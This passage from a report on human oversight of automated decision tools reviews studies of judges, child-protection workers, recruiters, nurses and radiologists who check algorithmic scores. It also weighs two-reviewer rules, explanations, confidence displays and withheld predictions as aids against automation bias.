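| Judge and tool agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The tool was about equally strict in both places, but Wisconsin judges who departed from it usually did so to release someone, while Utah judges usually did so to demand money. A finding that judges improve on the score in one court therefore does not necessarily hold in another, even when both use the same tool.

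Whether the Utah judges decided better with the score depends on how harmful people consider cash bail. Their decisions with the score were milder, so the more harmful people consider cash bail, the more often the data support those decisions. Under many other assumptions, the data don't show whether decisions were better with the score or without it.

Imai and colleagues also note that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Defendants who would offend only if released can get the same risk score as those who would offend either way, although bail prevents crime only in the first group. Others might offend only if the judge requires bail, for example because they lose their job while in jail. A fuller assessment of oversight would credit a judge for requiring bail only when it prevents an offence.

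This assessment requires a stronger assumption than the Wisconsin method does. It assumes that no information hidden from the researchers influenced both the judges' decisions and the defendants' behaviour. This is more believable here than usual because the researchers obtained the files the judges had seen, including the police statements. But the harms they assigned to bail and crime were only illustrative, and they did not ask the judges or the public how harmful they considered each.

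Other research on courts also suggests small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. It found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores faded over time.

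### Child protection workers and a faulty score

Some of the strongest evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. If they miss a case, a child may be injured. An unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family's private life and can traumatize the child.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. It predicts the chance that the county will later remove a child from home and the chance that someone will report the child again, and displays the highest result for any child in the case. If the score for predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

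The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the data behind the scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if an event in a family's history had never happened. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were wrong enough to change whether the worker needed approval. The county made the fault public, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to test whether workers had noticed bad scores.

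Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screening decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so the workers were paying attention to it. The second finding matters because workers with reasonably good judgement who ignored every score would also have agreed with it less often when it was wrong.

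The workers had information that the tool lacked. They heard the caller's account of what had happened to the child, which the tool did not use, and they could open the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, stresses that workers had access to the correct child welfare history when the tool had miscalculated it. A worker could therefore see an earlier report that the tool had counted as zero. Workers could also consider recent investigations and the resources available, neither of which was part of the predicted risk.

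This makes the result impressive but rather narrow. The workers only had to notice that a score did not fit the evidence in front of them, not predict a child's future better than a sound statistical model. The study also defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the tool should have displayed. It shows that workers' decisions stayed closer to the corrected score, but not that fewer children came to harm. Some scores differed only because the facts had changed since the call, for example when investigators identified a different person as the perpetrator.

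### Racial disparities in child protection

In 2022 Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county. They estimated that if the tool had decided alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When workers made the decisions, the difference was nine points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites the study as evidence that workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes. In interviews, workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

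De-Arteaga and colleagues, by contrast, found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions before and after they had the tool. Together, the studies suggest that workers prevented the tool from increasing disparities, but that the tool did not make decisions much fairer.

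A smaller racial gap does not prove that workers investigated the right families. They could narrow the gap by leaving some Black children in danger, or by investigating white families without good reason. Ruling out these possibilities would require tracking what happened to the children, which runs into the selective labels problem again because an investigation can itself prevent harm.

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) found that, in another American agency, giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. It suggests that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. An overseer may therefore need a system's help to treat people equally in one agency but have to protect people from the system in another.

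Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of American bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. This contributed to a larger racial gap in jailing after courts began using the scores.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared candidate selection by recruiters, by an algorithm, and by the two together at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a program suggests 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. A recruiter can look through the list and then search for more people, or ignore the list and only search. The screen hides candidates' names, photos and gender. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

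Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance using parity, the share of available women contacted divided by the share of available men contacted. A value of 1 means equal treatment by this measure. The 80% rule for hiring uses the same kind of ratio. Where candidates had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from first names.

| Who chose the candidates | Parity |
|---|---|
| Program alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
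| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from their own later searches | 0.88 |

The recruiters clearly improved on the program. In the 37,070 vacancies where they used the list, its top suggestions had a parity of 0.71, and the people the recruiters contacted had a parity of 0.85. This comparison is fairly convincing because both figures are for the same jobs.

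Whether recruiters did better with the program than without it is less certain, because they chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. The program's suggestions were already more balanced for the vacancies in which recruiters used it. Weighting by the number of vacancies puts its parity for the other vacancies at about 0.68, which is 0.03 lower. That gap is close to the 0.04 by which recruiters with the list outperformed those without it, so the choice of vacancies may explain much of the apparent gain. Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that the vacancies were not randomly assigned, but still conclude that the combination of recruiters and program is "more than the sum of its parts".

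It is also unclear how recruiters improved the balance without seeing anyone's gender. Parity rose from 0.73 among the candidates they viewed to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted, which suggests that closer attention helped. Recruiters may have been aiming for variety, perhaps without realising it. The program may have learned biases from a time when recruiters could still see names and photos.

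The ratio also has the weakness that it counts everyone in the database, not only people qualified for the job. If Jobindex handles many vacancies for electricians, parity will be low even if recruiters treat every qualified woman fairly. Calculating parity separately for each of 87 job categories partly addresses this, and women were still under-represented in about 85% of them. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, parity was only 0.73. For executives and board members it was 1.39, in favour of women.

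Better gender balance among the people contacted coincided with a very slightly higher share of interested replies, so recruiters do not seem to have achieved balance by contacting unsuitable women. But Jobindex does not know whom the companies hired, and a fairer list of contacts can still lead to an unfair appointment.

### When human review improves on the system

Workers in Allegheny County succeeded because they had relevant information from outside the system. But reviewers also have to pick out the facts that matter, as a 2025 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang shows. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it examined overrides by 62 American judges, who could all look beyond the algorithm's score, and found that some of them outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges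 who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with an address in another state, although such an address predicted misconduct poorly.

An overseer can be useful without being more accurate than the system overall, as long as she can recognise some of its errors. The Allegheny workers could draw on a caller's words or a record the tool had missed, while the participants in the heart-sound trial had little beyond the recording.

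Letting overseers do some of the work independently also seems to help. Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database after seeing the program's list, and this later search produced their most balanced choices. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had to choose between two applicants the system had already rated, and they adopted some of its discrimination. The two studies differ in many other ways, including whether people could see an applicant's gender, so this explanation needs a direct test.

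Even a good overseer may protect some people better than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where clerical errors had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly mild ones for violent offences. Their review therefore protected defendants from excessive punishment better than it protected anyone whose safety depended on a longer sentence.

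## One overseer or several

An ambulance service could try to compensate for one dispatcher's weaknesses by adding a second. The second dispatcher might catch errors the first misses, or might only repeat the same work while other callers wait. EU law requires a second person in only one situation.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. In the text that the European Commission published after the July 2026 amendments, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

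The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exemption can remove the second check where the person identified has the most to lose. One argument for the exemption is that police looking for an abducted child may have to act before a second officer is free. The word "separately" suggests that each person should examine the match alone, but the paragraph does not specify whether the second may know the first's decision.

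### What a second person can add

Suppose two overseers each miss 30% of a system's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors, so together they catch 91%. A third independent overseer with the same miss rate would raise this to 97.3%.

Two people who look at the same screen rarely miss errors independently. Two dispatchers would both read "her dress is tight" and both struggle with the poor line. If each misses a share p of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

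share missed by both = p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. The second person still helps, but much less than if the two missed errors independently. If r is 1, both miss the same errors and the second person adds nothing.

The benefit also depends on whether the service lets either dispatcher change a ranking alone or requires both to agree. The table shows the results of both rules for the earlier example of 1,000 calls, in which the software ranks 20 badly and each dispatcher has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

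| Who may override | Bad rankings caught (of 20) | Sound rankings rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One dispatcher working alone | 14 | 49 |
| Either of two, independent | 18 | 96 |
| Either of two, correlation 0.5 | 16 | 72 |
| Only both together, independent | 10 | 2 |
| Only both together, correlation 0.5 | 12 | 26 |

Letting either dispatcher override reduces missed errors but increases wrong overrides. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates wrong overrides if they judge independently, but the pair then misses more errors than one dispatcher would. In this example, letting either override does less harm than relying on one dispatcher, but only if a missed error is more than about 11 times as harmful as a wrong override. Below that ratio, requiring agreement is better. A service could therefore let either dispatcher raise a possible heart attack to level A, and require both to agree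 before changing the level of a minor injury.

Part of the pair's advantage comes from objecting more readily, which one dispatcher could also do. If she raised as many false alarms as the independent pair, she would catch about 81% of the bad rankings, compared with the pair's 91%. If the pair's judgements had a correlation of 0.5, the same comparison would give 76% for her and 80.5% for the pair, a difference of less than one bad ranking per 1,000 calls.

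Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a biometric match, so either can block it. This reduces false matches but loses some true ones, which favours the rights of people the system wrongly identifies. Suppose a system flags 120 people, and 100 of the matches are false. One checker who rejects 70% of false matches and 5% of true ones would let through 30 false matches and 19 true ones. Two such checkers working independently would let through nine false matches and 18 true ones. If their decisions on false matches had a correlation of 0.5, they would let through about 20 false matches.

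### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. In an independent double-check, each nurse verifies the patient, drug and dose separately. In a "primed" double-check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the expected dose.

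Nurses on real wards rarely check each other's work independently. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of the 3,563, or 1%, and a primed one for 92.5%. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

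Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose when they did not have to (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps nurses ask for help when they have a real doubt, and then pay attention to the answer. But more careful nurses may also ask more often, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

Earlier research was too weak to settle whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found only three of good quality, one of which linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. In one simulation described in the review, nurses noticed a wrong dose 9% of the time with a single check and 33% of the time with a double check, but the two groups gave different drugs, which makes the comparison uncertain.

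A randomised trial by Westbrook and colleagues, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), then tested whether enforcing independence helps. Pairs drawn from 82 nurses gave medicines in simulated sessions, sometimes with single checks and sometimes with independent double-checks. The researchers had planted errors in the medicines, and the nurses caught 66.3% of these errors with single checks and 77.7% with double-checks.

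If the nurses' misses had been independent, double-checks should have caught about 89% of errors (1 − 0.337²). By the formula for two overseers, the actual result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between their misses. This figure is rough because it assumes that each nurse tried as hard in a pair as she did alone, and the trial suggests that some did not.

All of the gain came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% and 67.0%, not a significant difference. They caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own.

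Independent double-checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and nurses said the checks were not feasible on busy wards. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. A study registered with ISRCTN, a clinical research register, estimates that double-checking costs Britain's National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year.

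Even nurses who check the right step can miss an error in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error but had not noticed it.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. The case against routine primed checks is strong, but her trial found a substantial benefit when experienced nurses checked independently. A few thousand patients may also be too few to show whether double-checks prevent a rare, catastrophic overdose.

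### When people rely on a partner

Whether people try less hard when working in pairs depends on the task and on what they know about each other's work. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. In the first experiment, some worked alone, and others believed that a partner would inspect the same images before or after them and that neither would see the other's marks. Believing they had a partner did not reduce their effort. Combining the results of two such people gave a detection rate of 71%, compared with 40% for people working alone. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6.

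In the second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last part of the task the marks disappeared, as if the partner had become tired, but the pairs still found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%. Each group had only about 20 members, so Cymek could reliably detect only large differences in effort.

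Cymek also reviews some earlier experiments that more closely resemble the oversight of automated decisions, and pairs did worse in them. People monitoring a simulated chemical plant checked the automated decisions less often in pairs than alone. In one of these studies, the two partners together checked no more decisions than one person did. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In all these studies, the partners worked on the same system at the same time, as two dispatchers in one control room would.

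A single overseer can also rely on the machine as if it were a colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that marked about 95% of the defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it missed, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at almost the whole surface of the boards, so the students working after the robot probably paid less attention to what they saw. A second dispatcher who sees both the software's ranking and her colleague's approval would have two reasons to check less carefully. She would probably contribute more if she heard the call before seeing either.

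### The Swedish breast screening trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists. The trial also tested whether AI support could replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support.

The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software had been trained and tested on more than 200,000 scans, as The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports.

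The most important measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. In January, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published these results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with earlier analyses.

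| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

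Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez notes that the difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The trial showed this, as the ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), but the researchers reported this only descriptively.

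AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without it. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

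### Why screening can need fewer readers

MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with a well-tested system can replace two for most women. It does not show that the second radiologist was useless, because the trial added AI support at the same time as it reduced the number of readers. A group with AI support and two readers for everyone might have done better. Two radiologists also still read the examinations that the software rated most suspicious.

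Several features of screening make this arrangement easier to justify. Radiologists answer one narrow question about a standard set of images. Biopsies and later diagnoses reveal most of their mistakes, and a screening programme examines enough women for error rates to be compared. The statistics also capture the main harms, missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

An ambulance service could run a similar trial for part of the dispatcher's work, comparing one dispatcher with two and using hospital diagnoses to count missed heart attacks. It would have to measure crashes and unequal error rates separately.

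Sending only doubtful cases to two people also depends on the software identifying those cases correctly. In the study of different versions of a screening model, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. More than half of these cancers, which screening had missed, would therefore have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. A change of version could also change which women get two readers, without anyone at the clinic deciding this. In the control room, the software might transcribe the caller's word as "dress" with high confidence, and so never send his call to a second dispatcher.

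### Giving overseers different jobs

An organisation can give two overseers different work instead of having them repeat the same check. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer monitor the system as it runs and correct individual outputs. Those in the systemic layer look for problems across many cases and may have the system retrained or the work reorganised. Those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

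In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while clinical safety officers look for patterns in the errors. A committee can limit the system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. One person can hold more than one of these roles, so the radiologist can both use the system and oversee it. People in one layer can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer.

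An ambulance service could divide the work like this:

| Layer | Person | What they examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Dispatcher | One call, its transcript and its ranking | Change the level |
| Systemic | Analyst | Months of rankings, hospital diagnoses and crew accidents | Ask the provider to correct the software, or change how calls reach dispatchers |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Legal duties, complaints and reports from the other two | Suspend the software and notify the provider and the authorities |

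This division avoids some of the correlation between two dispatchers, because the analyst has information that neither of them would have. She can compare callers with and without foreign accents, which takes hundreds of calls. One analyst could also serve every shift, whereas the service would need a second dispatcher around the clock. But the analyst would find the problem too late to help the frightened man's mother. Only someone listening to the call can do that, so the service still has to give the dispatcher enough time.

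Members of the public can add information too. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the seminar that led to this framework, Motahhare Eslami describes how users of online platforms have uncovered harms that formal audits missed. Callers could similarly help the analyst by reporting that an ambulance came too late. Their complaints would not replace her statistics, since people who struggle to make themselves understood on an emergency call may also find it harder to complain.

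People in the real-time layer can also divide their work. In Gaube and colleagues' example of air traffic control, controllers handle the aircraft in their own part of the airspace, while a more senior colleague watches the workload across several parts and can split or merge them. An ambulance service could have one person watch for dispatchers with too many calls rather than recheck their rankings. But Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can fail if it is unclear who is responsible for what.

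### Two overseers in a hiring department

The same problem appeared when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring. In their example, an AI system transcribes applicants' video interviews and scores their suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. The hiring manager can see warnings about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore a score and assess the applicant herself. A technician monitors performance and fairness across groups. Compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment.

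Writing down the roles and the thresholds for decisions revealed a risk that it would be unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible. Gaube and colleagues conclude that the roles and accountability arrangements need to be clearer. Their description suggests how this confusion could arise. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the system, each decides at their own discretion when to intervene, and they document their decisions by reporting to one another. The technician could report a gap between groups and wait for a compliance officer to stop the system, while the officer assumes that the technician would already have stopped it if the gap were serious.

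The hiring manager has a conflict of her own, because she is also responsible for filling the job quickly. She might leave a doubtful score in place, assuming the technician will catch any real problem. But the technician cannot catch a problem with an individual applicant, because the group figures may look normal even when one person's transcript is nonsense.

Gaube and colleagues developed the hiring case and three others to test whether their framework was practical. They did not measure whether dividing oversight into layers reduces harm, but the cases show what an organisation has to settle before it adds overseers. In the control room, the ambulance service could make the analyst responsible for reporting any gap in error rates above a set size, and the compliance officer responsible for deciding within a day whether to suspend the software. It would also need to name a deputy for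 each, and tell the dispatcher to correct the call she is handling without waiting for either of them.

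## Aids for the overseer and tests of whether oversight works

An ambulance service can also try to help the dispatcher directly by changing what the software shows, when it shows it, and how she trains. Most trials of such aids come from medicine and measure only whether doctors reach the right diagnosis, so they rarely show whether an aid that improves health also harms safety or equal treatment.

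### Explaining the system's advice

An explanation should let the overseer check how the system reached its output. If software marks the part of a chest X-ray that led it to diagnose pneumonia, and that part looks healthy, the doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

A randomised study of 457 American clinicians, published in 2023, found little benefit from explanations of this kind. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one.

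| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points clinicians lost with the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not a statistically significant improvement. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that an explanation helps only clinicians who understand it. The study scored diagnoses, so it tested effects on health but not on equal treatment.

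Other results are similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The second gain was not significant. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept both right and wrong recommendations more often. Reasons in words may work better than marks on an image, since physicians in another study corrected more of a language model's errors when it gave its reasoning. Highlighting "her dress is tight" as the software's reason for level B might help the dispatcher, because the phrase is so odd.

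### Warning people about unfair advice

Explanations can also describe a system's unfairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. The researchers adapted real arrest records so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

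Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. But the gap between their accuracy for Black and white candidates shrank, as did the gap between men and women. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is the number of decisions. Someone who judges everyone equally well will still do better on one group by chance, and this gap tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions. The last column below gives the average gap for a person who is right 60% of the time about both groups.

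| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | about 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | about 19 points |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | about 14 points |

All the reported gaps are slightly smaller than chance alone would produce. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with that result. The charts also came from a random number generator, so they contained no information about the recommendations.

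The study therefore does not establish that the charts made treatment more equal. Participants rated the version with charts lower for ease of use (65 out of 100, compared with 73 for recommendations alone). They agreed with the AI about as often with the charts as without them, so the charts did not measurably reduce automation bias.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A nudge is a small change to what people see that steers them without restricting their choice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a randomised trial. In the trial, 72 doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

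One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a numeric rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that planted errors could still mislead doctors who had taken a course on AI.

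The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Some doctors may have relied on the light instead of examining the case more closely. Relying on the light works only if the other models do not share ChatGPT's mistake. If several transcription programs misheard the same accent, a green light would make the dispatcher more confident in a wrong ranking. The trial found a gain for health, but its score did not measure equal treatment, where shared errors could do the most damage.

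### Deciding before seeing the advice

An overseer who gives her own answer before seeing the system's cannot use the system's answer as an anchor. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato 2022) tested this procedure in radiology. Participants who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The procedure seems to have made them more attached to their own answers without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

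*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, also gives little support for having clinicians answer before seeing the AI's opinion. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who consulted AI at the start scored 85%, those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The two ways of using AI did not differ significantly overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first did not protect participants in the heart-sound trial either.

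The order does affect how much influence advice has. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of consumer reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews, and often changed nothing when they came afterwards. Reducing that influence helps only where the person judges better than the system. The ambulance service could hide the ranking until the dispatcher has chosen a level, but only for calls with poor sound or a strong accent. On other calls, this would use up part of her 20 seconds and might lead her to reject good rankings. The medical trials measured only health, so it is not known whether delaying the ranking would lead to more equal treatment of callers.

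### Showing how sure the system is

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several screen designs. Displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and depart from it when it was wrong, while explanations had little effect. People who saw a chart of the system's past performance still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

A system can show a set of plausible answers instead of a percentage. A clear call might get "level B" and an unclear one "level A, B or C". Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%, which is called coverage.

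Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave such sets to paid volunteers in randomised experiments on three tasks. They measured how much the sets improved accuracy for each group in the data, and then took the largest difference between groups:

disparate impact = largest gain for any group − smallest gain for any group.

If the sets improved dispatchers' accuracy by 10 percentage points for callers with a local accent and by 4 for callers with a foreign one, the disparate impact would be 6 points. The volunteers' gains were unequal in this way, so decisions improved on average but treatment became less equal.

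Requiring the same coverage for every group, as many researchers had recommended, made the inequality worse. To include the right answer 90% of the time for callers it classifies less accurately, the software has to add levels to their sets, while it can remove levels from everyone else's. People make better use of short sets, so the callers whom the software already classified more accurately gain most. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long instead, although the software would then leave out the right answer more often for the group it classifies less accurately.

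### Sending only selected cases to a person

A service can also ask the overseer to check only the system's least certain outputs. Suppose the software picks out the 100 least certain of 1,000 rankings, and these include 12 of the 20 bad ones. With her usual hit rate of 70% and false alarm rate of 5%, the dispatcher corrects about eight bad rankings and wrongly changes about four good ones. About two-thirds of her overrides are right, compared with 22% when she checks everything. But she corrects about six fewer bad rankings, although having more time for each call might narrow that gap.

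The overseer may also need to see less of the system's output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but no better on those it had got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. The experiment measured accuracy on a mixture of tasks, not effects on safety, health or fundamental rights.

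Low confidence is also an imperfect guide to where a person can help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) points out that full automation may not be best when people have information the AI lacks. On a very poor line, the software and the dispatcher may both fail to understand the caller. On another call, the dispatcher may learn something from the fear in the caller's voice, even though the software has given its transcript a high confidence score. If the software gave lower scores to calls with foreign accents, those callers would get more of the dispatcher's attention, but they might also wait longer for it.

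### Withholding unreliable advice

Some designers hide advice that is likely to mislead, partly because automation bias can remain even when a system helps overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes 40 clinicians whose accuracy on knee scans rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

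Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested withholding predictions with 259 clinicians, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. They selected 28 predictions, only about 10% of which were correct. One group saw these predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the diagnoses to which those 28 predictions applied.

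| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition wrongly diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding almost restored accuracy but changed the types of error. The increase in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, but a similar increase in missed treatments was. Withholding would therefore both help and harm patients, since fewer would get treatment they did not need and more would go without treatment they needed.

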